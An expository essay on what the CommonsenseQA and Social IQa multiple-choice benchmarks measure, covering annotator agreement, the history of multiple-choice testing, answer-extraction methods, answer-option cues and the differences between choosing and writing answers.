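# Multiple-choice commonsense benchmarks and annotator disagreement: what CommonsenseQA and Social IQa measure and miss

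## What do CommonsenseQA and Social IQa ask a model to do?

CommonsenseQA and Social IQa are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning for language models, which are programs that learn to process and produce text from large collections of writing. Both tests appeared in 2019. Each is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with stored answers that lets researchers compare different models' scores on the same test. The questions require no specialist knowledge and cover where things usually are, what causes what, and how people feel and behave.

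*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its test with this question: on a sunny day, where on a river can you hold a cup upright to catch water? The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain, and the answer marked correct is waterfall. An upright cup fills only from above, and the sunshine rules out rain, so the water has to fall from somewhere else. A reader supplies these steps from experience, since the question doesn't include them.

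Each question in Social IQa follows a short story (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, *Social IQA*, 2019). In one story, "Alex spilled the food she just prepared all over the floor", making a huge mess. The model must choose whether Alex will next want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. The answer marked correct is to mop up.

An *item* is one such question with its answer options and, in Social IQa, its story. "Mop up" is the item's *gold label*, the option the benchmark stores as correct. The gold labels together make up the *answer key*. The other options are *distractors*, which score nothing. Both teams hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write and check the items. These workers are *annotators*, a term for anyone who writes, answers or rates items.

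Whether an option is a distractor depends only on the question. Talmor and colleagues' annotators wrote two more questions about the same river, one of them about where to stand to watch the water fall and stay dry. For that question, "bridge" is the gold label and "waterfall" becomes a distractor.

| | CommonsenseQA | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 12,247 | 37,588 |
| Options per item | 5 | 3 |
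| Story before the question | no | yes |
| Accuracy from guessing | 20% | 33.3% |
| Best model in 2019 (BERT-large) | 55.9% | 64.5% |
| People in 2019 | 88.9% | 84.4% |

The *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard*, the team's own results page, lists 12,102 items for version 1.11, slightly fewer than the paper reports. It also lists a discontinued version with 9,500 items and three options per item. Models may train on most of the items in both collections before the test. Talmor and colleagues set aside a tenth of the CommonsenseQA items, roughly 1,200, for the final test. Social IQa has 33,410 items for training, 1,954 for development and 2,224 for the test. A published score is therefore usually based on one or two thousand items.

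The two benchmarks also test different kinds of knowledge. Talmor and colleagues analyzed what a person has to know to answer 100 of the CommonsenseQA questions. They found that 41% needed knowledge of where things are, 23% needed cause and effect, and only 15% needed social conventions. Social IQa questions are all about people. About 29% concern what someone will want to do next, 21% how someone will feel, and 12% why someone acted as they did.

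*Accuracy*, the usual score on both tests, is the share of items on which the chosen option matches the gold label. It gives no partial credit. A model that has Alex taste the food loses as much as one that has her run around in the mess, although a person might find one of these much stranger than the other. Random guessing gets one item in five right on CommonsenseQA and one in three on Social IQa, so the meaningful baseline for a score is this *chance level* rather than zero.

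Guessing scores higher on Social IQa than on CommonsenseQA because Social IQa has fewer options per question, so raw scores make it look easier by comparison. BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 8.6 points higher on Social IQa, but nearly all of that difference comes from the number of options. The model covered 47% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on Social IQa, and 45% on CommonsenseQA.

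These model scores are out of date. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, tested nine newer models on a small sample from each benchmark. One model, Yi 34B, chose the gold label on 86.1% of the CommonsenseQA items and 87.0% of the Social IQa items, compared with 87.4% and 89.1% for the majority vote of their human annotators. By 2024, the wide gap of 2019 had shrunk to a point or two. The 2019 human score for CommonsenseQA also comes from a small sample. Five people answered each of 100 questions, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Social IQa is still in use. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 models on it in its original three-option form.

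### Choosing an option and writing an answer

Researchers calculate a model's choice in several ways. For BERT-large, Sap and colleagues joined the story, the question and each option into a single string, had the model give each string a score, and took the option with the highest score. Gevers and Daelemans did not use a trained scorer. They measured the probability a model assigns to the wording of each option as a continuation of the question, averaged over the option's length so that long options are not penalized, and took the highest. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, built models specifically to pick from listed outcomes and allowed only the option labels as the first token of the reply.

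Each of these set-ups always selects one of the given options. If all three options for Alex were absurd, the procedure would still select the least improbable one and record it like any other answer. The model has no way to reject the options or give a different answer.

*Closed output*, which is not an established technical term, describes this arrangement, in which the model can only select from the options it is given. *Open output* means the model writes its own answer without seeing any options. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between a "closed-ended response format", such as multiple choice or true/false, and "open-ended generation". Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied, 28 were closed-ended and 31 were open-ended.

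Without the three answer options, the Social IQa question about what Alex will want to do next becomes an open-output item. A model might write "clean the floor", "start cooking again", "order a pizza" or "keep the dog out of the kitchen". None of these is on the Social IQa list, but a sensible person could give any of them. Most markers would accept "clean the floor" because it is close to the gold label, "mop up". "Order a pizza" is harder to mark. It is a reasonable guess about a hungry person whose dinner is on the floor, but it does not mean the same as the gold label, so someone has to decide whether to count it as wrong.

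Because the model chooses from fixed options, a computer can score its answer by comparing it with the answer key, and no marker has to judge it. But the score doesn't show whether the model would have thought of mopping up unprompted or only recognised it as better than running around in the mess.

### How researchers measure agreement between annotators

An answer key for questions like these comes from human judgment, so it matters how often people agree. If two annotators separately answer the same 100 Social IQa items and pick the same option on 80, their *raw agreement*, the share of items on which their answers match, is 80%.

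Two people would sometimes choose the same answer even if they never read the items. If each picks at random from three options, the chance that both pick any given option is one in nine, so they would match on about 33 items in 100. They would match on 20 in 100 with five options and 50 in 100 with two, so 80% agreement is a weaker result when there are fewer options.

The remedy is to subtract what chance would supply and see how much of the remaining room the annotators filled. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), a standard survey of the subject, give the shared form of the best-known coefficients:

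agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, chance accounts for 33 matches and leaves room for 67 more. The annotators achieved 47 of those 67, which gives 0.70.

The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for two annotators, estimates it from how often each annotator uses each label. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One annotator labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40. If both assigned labels at random at those rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the utterances, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

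Correcting for chance agreement lowers the score most when one label is rare. In a later handbook chapter, Artstein gives the example of finding about 200 words that signal the renaming of a gene in a text of some 19,000. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text, but their kappa would be slightly below zero.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It uses all annotators' pooled answers to estimate the disagreement expected by chance. When all disagreements count equally, it is almost the same as a kappa-type coefficient computed on pooled answers. Its advantage is that it works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*. It can also treat some disagreements as smaller than others, which suits ratings, where a 4 against a 5 is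 a milder conflict than a 1 against a 5.

On either coefficient, 1 means that the annotators always agreed, 0 means that they agreed as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they agreed less often than that. A value of 0.5 is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which is 67% raw agreement with three equally popular options and 60% with five.

Actual values for the two benchmarks are somewhat higher. Sap and colleagues reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 after three workers answered each training item. (Cohen's original formula takes only two annotators, so this is presumably an average over pairs or an extended version.) Palta and colleagues had new annotators answer 125 items from each benchmark and found an alpha of 0.66 on Social IQa and 0.71 on CommonsenseQA. If the annotators used the option positions about equally often, both alphas correspond to raw agreement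 of roughly 77%. CommonsenseQA has the higher alpha because its five options make chance agreement less likely.

Researchers disagree about whether 0.70 is good. Sap and colleagues called it high. On a scale common in medicine, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, it counts as "substantial". Krippendorff's own field, content analysis, is stricter. Researchers there customarily treat values between .67 and .8 as fit only for tentative conclusions, and Krippendorff later described even .800 as "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio reviewed the dispute and concluded that setting an adequate level is "little more than a black art".

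A single coefficient for a whole benchmark also doesn't show which items people disagree on. With three options, a value of 0.70 could come from a test in which everyone agrees on 70 items out of 100 and guesses on the other 30, or from one in which about 89% of people choose the most popular answer to each item. Removing the 30 bad items would fix the first test, but removing items wouldn't fix the second, because the disagreement is spread across all of them.

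Agreement also does not prove that an answer is right. As Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. According to James, low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material, so it does not prove carelessness.

### Two separate design choices

CommonsenseQA and Social IQa ask a model to choose from a list of answers, and they count only one as correct. These two design decisions need not go together, and critics often object to both at once, but for different reasons. Gevers and Daelemans cite one set of studies on whether multiple choice reflects how models behave in practice, and another on answer labels that conflict with people's preferences or vary between populations. Palta and colleagues focus on the labels, arguing that everyday questions usually have many answers of varying plausibility, while the benchmarks require a single correct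 one.

In the question about Alex's kitchen floor, the output format and the number of acceptable answers could be changed separately. Researchers could keep the three options and give credit according to how many people choose each, so that an answer chosen by a sizeable minority gets some credit. The output would still be closed, but more than one answer would be acceptable. Or they could remove the options and let the model write freely, but accept only replies that mean "mop up". The output would then be open, but the pizza answer would still be marked wrong.

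These benchmarks raise two questions. What does a test miss by making the model choose from a list, when it might have written a better or worse answer than any of the options? And what does a test miss by accepting only one answer, when people who read the same story give several?

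## Why did multiple choice become the standard test?

The fixed list of answers and the single right answer are both older than computers. The Kansas Silent Reading Test, which the American educator Frederick Kelly published in 1915 (some accounts say 1914), combined them. Kelly had finished his doctoral dissertation, on teachers' marks, in 1914. Davidson reports in *A Short History of Standardised Tests* that Kelly thought marks depended too much on the individual teacher's judgment and that marking took too long. To address both problems, he used questions that pupils answered by drawing a line around a printed word.

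Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025) reprint two of Kelly's items in *The History of Educational Measurement*. In one, the pupil thinks about the peel of apples and oranges and circles the fruit with the thinner peel. In the other, the pupil completes "I cannot _______ the girl who has the flag" with *red*, *see* or *come*.

Kelly saw that the format limits which questions a tester can ask. He insisted on questions with wholly right or wholly wrong answers and no room for interpretation. In another of his items, pupils choose which animal is useful on a farm: cow, tiger, rat or wolf. The instructions say "No other answer is right", and a pupil who draws the line under "cow" instead of around it scores nothing. Questions about peel and farm animals can meet Kelly's condition, but it is much harder to meet when the question is what Alex will want to do after dropping her dinner on the floor.

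### From army recruits to language models

Kelly's method came into mass use during the First World War. In 1917 a committee of psychologists under Robert Yerkes planned to test American recruits one at a time, then realized it needed a test for whole groups. Most of the resulting Army Alpha test was multiple choice, although a few parts required a written answer, such as the total of 30 men and 7 men. The army examined about 1.7 million men. Schools soon adopted group testing too, and according to Clauser and colleagues, more than three million students took group intelligence tests in the 1922–23 school year.

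University admissions tests became multiple choice for the same reason that had motivated Kelly. The College Board, an association of American colleges, had set essay examinations since 1901, but in the 1920s its members complained that the scoring was subjective. In 1926 the board adopted the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which the psychologist Carl Brigham had adapted from the Army Alpha. Candidates had 97 minutes to answer 315 multiple-choice questions, or about 18 seconds per question.

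Marking by hand was still slow. The National Academy of Engineering's *Reynold B. Johnson* (2001), a memorial tribute, describes how IBM bought a scoring machine from Johnson, an unemployed high school teacher, and announced it in 1937 as the IBM 805. Pencil marks conduct electricity, so the machine could count right and wrong answers by measuring the current through them. Later E. F. Lindquist, who ran a large testing program in Iowa, introduced the first optical scanner for multiple-choice answers, which, like the IBM 805, could not mark essays.

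Many educators disliked the format from the start. Davidson writes that they thought essays showed how a pupil connects and organizes ideas, while multiple choice rewarded remembering isolated facts.

Computer scientists working on language first borrowed questions from human exams and later wrote their own. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces this history. COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, appeared in 2011 with 1,000 questions. Each describes an event and asks which of two alternatives is the more plausible cause or result. The Winograd schemas of 2012 require the reader to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. MCTest followed in 2013 with multiple-choice questions about short fictional stories. Social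 IQa gives the model a story, as MCTest does, and asks for the most plausible continuation, much as COPA does.

These early sets were small, and by 2018 language models such as BERT were good enough that researchers wanted harder tests. Models at the time also learned each task by training on thousands of examples, and researchers could get that many questions written by hiring people through online marketplaces. Sets based on school science appeared in 2018, and CommonsenseQA and Social IQa followed a year later with tens of thousands of items between them.

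### From one option at a time to the whole list

The first models tested on these benchmarks, including BERT, scored each option separately, without the other options in the input. After 2020, models became good enough at generating text to answer the questions as a person does. In 2023, Robinson and Wingate put the question and all the labeled options into one prompt and had the model answer with a label. This format was easy to score and resembled a human exam, and Balepur and colleagues say it soon became standard.

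The two procedures can give different results on the same item. When a program compares the probabilities of separate phrases, a sensible option can lose because its wording is unusual. A model that sees the whole list can compare the options' meanings and rule some out, but their order can also sway it. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, gave five models lists of Korean sentences in which exactly one sentence had a spelling or spacing error. On the harder lists of 100 sentences, one model, HyperCLOVAX-Think, strongly favored the top of the list. The share of its answers that fell in the first ten positions was 53 percentage points higher than the share of errors there. Lists of three or five options leave less room for this bias but don't rule it out.

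The older procedure, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, is still in use. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, used it to test 30 models on four-option quiz questions in six languages. They chose it because it avoids collecting free-form answers and standardizing their wording, and allows direct comparison across models and languages. It also suits *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A base model may not reply with a letter when asked for one, but it always assigns some probability to each option. Two published scores on the same benchmark can therefore come from different procedures, and a gap of a few points between them may be due entirely to that difference rather than to the models.

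### Do the reasons for the format hold up?

When researchers built CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, they had no good automatic way to grade free text. The usual methods counted shared words. BLEU, a machine translation measure, checks how many of the words and short phrases in a model's text also occur in a human-written reference. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* that such measures break down when many different outputs are acceptable. Their example is a blog post titled "Recipes for success this Holiday season", which could explain how to roast a turkey or how to cope with holiday travel. Short answers have the same problem. If the reference answer is "mop up", "clean the floor" shares no words with it and "give up" shares one, so a word count would score the worse answer higher.

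Paying people to grade written answers is expensive. Dou and colleagues paid workers $3.50 for each paragraph they checked for errors and collected about 13,000 of these annotations, for a total of roughly $45,000. Marking a short answer right or wrong would cost far less, but the graders would have to be paid again for every new model. Most of the cost of a multiple-choice test comes at the start, when people write the options and settle the answer key. After that, scoring another model costs almost nothing beyond running it.

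This argument has weakened since 2019 because language models can now grade the answers. They can treat "clean the floor" and "mop up" as nearly the same answer, and they cost much less than human graders. The case for multiple choice now depends more on whether these models grade consistently.

Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PRISMM-Bench* while defending their own use of multiple choice. In their benchmark, models look for inconsistencies in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. Eight models wrote free-form answers, and three judge models rated on a five-point scale how well each answer matched the known inconsistency. The rankings depended on the judge. When the judges saw the answers without the relevant parts of the paper, GLM 4.5V ranked InternVL3.5 38B third, GPT-5 ranked it fourth and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked it sixth. GPT-5 could also rate the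 same answer differently on a second reading. Selch and colleagues report that the judges tended to favor models from their own family, and conclude that multiple choice is more reproducible.

Their results are less damaging to model judges than that conclusion suggests. All three judges ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as the top two models, and they disagreed mainly about the middle of the ranking. The evidence of favoritism is mixed, since Gemini 2.5 Pro rated GPT-5's answers above its own when it wasn't given the paper. No human graded the answers, so the comparison can't show which judge was most accurate. It does support the narrower point that an answer key scores the same choice the same way every time.

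Even this consistency applies only to the scoring. GPT-5 always ran with some randomness, so it might have picked a different option if asked again. A repeatable score can also be misleading. In an early version of the same benchmark, another model chose the right option 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, compared with 25% for random guessing.

For Kelly, consistency meant that a pupil's mark no longer depended on which teacher read the paper. An answer key achieves this because someone decides the right answer once, in advance. Teachers who would have disagreed about an answer presumably still do, but their disagreement no longer affects the marks. This hardly matters for the apple and the orange, but when a question asks how someone will feel or what they will want, the key may count one reasonable opinion as correct and another as wrong.

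#### Rankings and difficulty

A multiple-choice test also produces a single score, which makes it easy to rank models. But small differences in score mean little, and many neighboring models on a leaderboard differ by less than the margin of error. CommonsenseQA has roughly 1,200 test items, so a score of 87% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. On a sample of 125 items, the size Palta and colleagues used in 2024, the margin is about six points.

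The score also depends on the distractors. Test designers see this as an advantage, because they can make an item harder without changing the question. Lee and Son kept the same 30 faulty sentences and changed only the correct sentences around them. The model EXAONE-4.0-32B found the error 99.8% of the time with four options and easy distractors, 81.2% of the time with four options from a pool that included harder distractors, and 14.0% of the time with 100 options from that pool.

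The models' ranking also changed. On the harder pool, HyperCLOVAX-Think scored higher than A.X-4.0 with four options (92.6% to 89.0%) but much lower with 100 options (21.2% to 56.6%).

Spelling is a good subject for this kind of adjustment, because a harder distractor is still a correctly spelled sentence. Lee and Son kept only sentences on which three spell checkers agreed, and left out cases where usage varies. Everyday reasoning has no equivalent check. The easiest way to make a Social IQa distractor harder is to make it more plausible, but at some point it becomes a second good answer. For example, it is easy to reject the answer that Alex tastes the food off the floor. Alex ordering a pizza would be a harder distractor, but many people would call it right.

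#### The authority of exams

Multiple choice is also familiar, since most people in the field have taken such tests. People and models can answer the same items, so researchers can compare their scores directly. Balepur and colleagues list this resemblance to human exams as one reason the format is popular. They also point out that exam boards are more cautious about it than AI researchers are. The SAT's makers have dropped question types they considered unsound, and the French baccalauréat relies on long essays.

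People can trust a test score more than they should because the test is familiar. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the conclusions psychologists were drawing from the Army Alpha, arguing among other things that the testers' choice of time limits had shaped the results. A year later Brigham used the same results to argue for eugenics. Companies make a different kind of claim about language models, but those claims can also go beyond what the test supports. Balepur and colleagues note that AI companies have used multiple-choice scores to show off their models, and that some have treated the scores as a measure of intelligence.

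### How much of AI testing is multiple choice?

Balepur and colleagues counted the multiple-choice tasks in three prominent collections from 2023 and 2024. Multiple-choice tasks made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford University, and 71% of those in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. They made up 79% of the tasks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. Much of the leaderboard's share comes from one collection, BIG-Bench, which supplies 21 multiple-choice tasks.

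People rarely ask chatbots anything like a multiple-choice question. Balepur and colleagues estimate, from a 2023 analysis of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, that 7.2% of requests asked the model to judge something, with 4.3% asking it to evaluate and 2.9% asking it to compare. Nearly all the rest asked for free-form text, such as code, an essay or an explanation. People who share their conversations may not be typical users, but the true figure would have to be four times as high to reach even HELM's share.

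How much this mismatch matters is debatable. A test can be predictive without resembling the task it predicts. A written driving test covers road signs and includes no driving, yet it can still identify people who don't know the rules. Multiple choice could work the same way for language models if the ones that recognize good answers were also the ones that write them. Balepur and colleagues doubt this, citing studies in which models were inconsistent between the two. They do think multiple choice is useful when the real task is comparing answers, as when one model judges another's work.

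The balance may also have shifted since those counts. In the 2026 survey by Akhtar and colleagues, closed formats were slightly less common than open ones. The survey counted whole benchmarks and the earlier figures counted tasks, so comparing them can't establish a trend, but multiple choice no longer looks like the default.

### What are the two benchmarks used for now?

We can learn little more about the strongest models from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. In 2024, Palta and colleagues found a small gap between the model and the human majority, well within the margin of error for their sample. A better model could gain only a few more points before any further gains came mostly from matching the answer key on items where people disagree with the key.

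The tests are still useful for weaker models. They are inexpensive to run, and researchers can score them from probabilities alone, so a developer can use them on a small model or on a base model partway through training. At that stage the score can still rise a lot, and the developer mainly wants to know whether it is rising. Flaws in the answer key do less harm here than in a comparison of two high-scoring models, because the same flaws affect every checkpoint of the same model.

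Researchers also use multiple-choice tests to compare methods on the same model. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, took a model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, and compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning and with several copies of the model working together. They list CommonsenseQA among the established benchmarks with a single correct option, but they found such benchmarks too narrow because they check only the final answer. They supplemented them with a test built from 100 exam passages, in which the model writes one correct option and three misleading ones, and a second model grades the result.

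## What does a multiple-choice score reward?

A multiple-choice score gives a model credit for choosing the gold label, however it gets there. A model may draw on information about how people behave, or it may only rule out options that sound odd. The score can also encourage developers who want a higher number to train their models on the same kind of question.

What earns credit also depends on which of three main procedures researchers use to read a choice from the model.

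### Reading a choice from a model

In 2019, both teams added a small classifier to BERT-large. BERT converts the joined text of story, question and option into a list of 1,024 numbers, called h below, and Sap and colleagues reduced this list to one score per option:

score = W₂ tanh(W₁h + b₁)

The program learns W₁, W₂ and b₁ from the training items, and tanh squeezes each intermediate value into the range from −1 to 1. A function called *softmax* then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

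share of an option = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all options)

The model's choice is the option with the largest share. If the three options for Alex score 2, 1 and −1, the first option's share is about 71%. If they score −8, −9 and −11, its share is still 71%, because only the differences between scores matter. A large share can therefore mean that an option scored well, or that it scored badly and the others scored even worse.

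A model that continues text can score the options without an added classifier. It assigns a probability to each *token*, a word or part of a word, given the question and the tokens before it. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of turning these probabilities into a score for each option.

An invented item shows how much this can matter. Dana has missed the last bus home. What will Dana do next? The options are "walk home", "call a friend for a lift" and "wave at the driver". Suppose that each word is one token, and that the model gives "walk" a probability of 0.10 and "home" 0.40 after "walk". The phrase has a probability of 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. The six words of "call a friend for a lift" get 0.10, 0.50, 0.30, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.50, which multiply to 0.003. The four words of "wave at the driver"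 get 0.005, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.0004.

| Option | Probability after the question | Average per word | Probability without the question | Ratio of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk home | **0.04** | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 100 |
| call a friend for a lift | 0.003 | **0.38** | 0.00001 | 300 |
| wave at the driver | 0.0004 | 0.14 | 0.000001 | **400** |

Each method picks a different option, even though the model and its probabilities are the same. Multiplying favors short options, since every extra word lowers the product. Averaging (here the geometric mean, which corresponds to averaging the logarithms) removes that penalty but can overcorrect, because the last words of a long phrase are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. The logarithm of the ratio in the last column is the *pointwise mutual information*. It discounts common phrases, but it can favor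 an option merely for fitting the topic. For example, mentioning a bus makes a driver far more likely to come up, whether or not waving at the driver would help Dana.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of such choices on a model with seven billion parameters. Its accuracy on Social IQa ranged from 43.9% with the worst settings to 48.5% with the best. The biggest gain there came from turning the question into the start of a sentence, such as "Jordan felt", for the option to complete. On HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending to a short description, the range was almost 20 points.

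Chat models usually see all the options and reply with a letter. A program can pick the letter that the model rates most probable as its first token, search the reply for a pattern such as "Answer: C", or pass the reply to another model that extracts the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with human readers on 1,000 replies from models of up to eight billion parameters. When the prompt required a fixed answer format, every method agreed closely with the readers (Cohen's kappa of 0.94 or more). When the prompt left the format open, kappa fell to 0.75 for the first-token method and 0.91 for pattern searching, while the better of two extraction models stayed at 0.96.

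Requiring a fixed format can lower scores, because models often do better if they can reason in writing first. In that study, average accuracy on a set of exam questions was 58.0% with a fixed format and 60.3% with step-by-step reasoning, as read by the extraction model. A pattern search gave only 57.6% for the same step-by-step replies because it found no answer in about 8% of them.

Punctuation alone can change a score. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) tested a model on 868 questions about video quality. The benchmark's official scoring program marked 17.3% of the answers correct, and a more lenient program marked 50.8% of the same answers correct. The official program did not accept letters in parentheses, which the model had used in 562 replies.

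### Separating a right answer from wrong ones

Whichever procedure they use, researchers give the model the right answer as part of the input. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain that every question has a set of correct answers. When the model writes its own response, the marker must decide whether it belongs to that set. In a multiple-choice test, the model receives one member of the set along with several wrong answers, and it scores only by picking that member.

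On the question about Alex, a model picking an answer from the list only has to distinguish "mop up" from tasting the food and running around in the mess. Any difference between the options can help, including tone or style.

This account assumes that every response is either correct or incorrect. That assumption is reasonable for most exam questions, but less so for a question about what someone will want.

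Even when the boundary between right and wrong answers is clear, a model can often pick out a correct answer that it can't produce. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B difficult mathematics problems in both multiple-choice and written-answer formats, using software to check the written answers. Agreement between success in the two formats was just 0.26 on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected coefficient similar to kappa. In 85% of the mismatches, the model chose the right option but wrote a wrong answer.

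### What the options give away

Sap and colleagues tested BERT-large with both the story and the question removed, leaving only the three answer options. It still chose the gold label 45.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 66.0% with the complete items. The model could therefore get over a third of its advantage over guessing from the options alone. Restoring either the story or the question raised its accuracy to about 52%.

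BERT-large had trained on thousands of Social IQa items. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021, without training it on any of the benchmarks. They picked the option whose text Gopher assigned the highest probability, first without the question and then with it. Besides Social IQa and HellaSwag, they used PIQA, which asks how to do practical tasks, and WinoGrande, a larger collection of puzzles in the style of the Winograd schemas.

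| Benchmark | Guessing | Gopher, options only | Gopher, complete item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA | 50.0% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande | 50.0% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

Social IQa holds up well here because its gold answers are hardly more probable as text than its distractors. Given only the answer options, Gopher scored just three points above guessing, and a version with 44 million parameters scored about the same, at 35.5%. On HellaSwag, by contrast, the options-only score rose from 25.8% for the smallest version to 57.0% for the largest, so part of the apparent progress in commonsense reasoning came from better recognition of likely sentences.

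The difference between 45.5% for BERT-large and 36.3% for Gopher suggests that the clues in Social IQa are mostly ones a model has to learn from the benchmark's own items. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and scoring methods differ, but Chandak and colleagues found the same pattern with a single model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, most with ten options, Qwen3-4B chose correctly 23% of the time when it saw only the options, compared with 10% for guessing. After training on options without questions, it reached 41% on items it had not seen.

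These clues are hard to remove. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce such problems, yet the trained model scored 93% on its options alone, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro expands the four options of an earlier test, MMLU, to ten, using options generated by GPT-4 Turbo. On MMLU, the trained model scored 39% from the options alone, where guessing gets 25%. Its advantage over guessing was about twice as large on MMLU-Pro.

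Models that reason at length before answering may find more clues in the answer options without special training. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) had models reason over the options alone. Every reasoning model in their comparison outscored every non-reasoning one, and the best, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above guessing.

#### The choice and order of distractors

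Distractors affect a score even when the model is given the question. Talmor and colleagues took many of their CommonsenseQA distractors from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, choosing concepts with the same relation to the question's topic as the gold label. When they replaced these and the handwritten distractors with random ConceptNet entries, but kept the questions and gold labels, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 92.3%.

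Random distractors raised the accuracy of even a very simple method from 29.1% to 54.0%. The method represents the question and each option as lists of numbers that reflect word associations, then picks the closest option. A model could therefore pass much of the test with random distractors by noticing which option belonged to the same topic as the question. Related distractors required finer distinctions, which BERT-large often failed to make. In a sample of 100 items, it scored 77.7% on questions with surface clues but 23.8% on questions where the answer had to meet two conditions and a distractor met one. One such question asks what a person can use to store a book while traveling. The gold label is "suitcase"; the distractor "library of congress" stores books but doesn't travel.

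A score of 55.9% therefore doesn't give the share of everyday facts that the model knows.

Option order affects scores less than it used to, at least for strong models and short lists. Molfese and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favored certain positions and reordering the options changed leaderboard rankings. When Piercy and colleagues shuffled the options on six video benchmarks in 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. But overall accuracy can stay stable even when shuffling changes individual answers, because newly wrong answers can offset newly correct ones.

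### The same questions with and without options

Giving a model the same questions in both formats is a direct way to compare choosing an answer with writing one. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote nearly 12,000 exam questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They kept only questions that still had a single clear answer without the options. The nine-billion-parameter model GLM4-9B got 47.7% right as multiple choice and 26.6% as open questions. It solved 76.7% in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. Guessing accounts for some of this difference, since random answers would get about half of the true/false questions right.

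The effect of the options also depends on what the question is about. In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,080 questions about recordings between ten minutes and more than two hours long, and posed each question with and without answer options. On questions about when something happened in the recording, the proprietary models lost about half their accuracy without the options. A model could recognize the right time from a list of four but not work it out unaided. Counting how often a sound occurred was hard in both formats, so the options helped little.

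The change of format also altered some rankings. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on multiple choice (72.3% to 66.3%) but lower on the open questions (49.4% to 54.6%). The open questions allow partial credit, so their scores can't be subtracted from the multiple-choice scores, but they can still be used to rank the models.

Huang and colleagues tried to remove guessable questions by discarding those that a language model could answer without the audio. GPT-5.4 still chose correctly 40.9% of the time from the questions and options alone, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Piercy and colleagues found the same problem with video. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored above chance on all six benchmarks without any footage. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person recordings, it scored 47.6%, while random guessing would average 20%.

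EgoSchema also shows why a gap between formats is hard to interpret. With the video, Gemini chose the correct option 80.6% of the time. When it wrote its own answers, one judge model accepted 22.6% and another accepted 30.2%. Piercy and colleagues then had a model match each written answer to the nearest option, and accuracy rose to 73.9%. Many of the rejected answers were evidently close to the gold label, but not close enough for the judges. However, matching can credit a vague answer just because the other options are further from it.

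In a further test, they hid the options from three systems that search a video step by step, and revealed them only when it was time to answer. On all six benchmarks, the systems scored within 3.4 points of their scores with the options visible from the start. The options did little to guide the search, and nearly all of their benefit came when the systems chose an answer.

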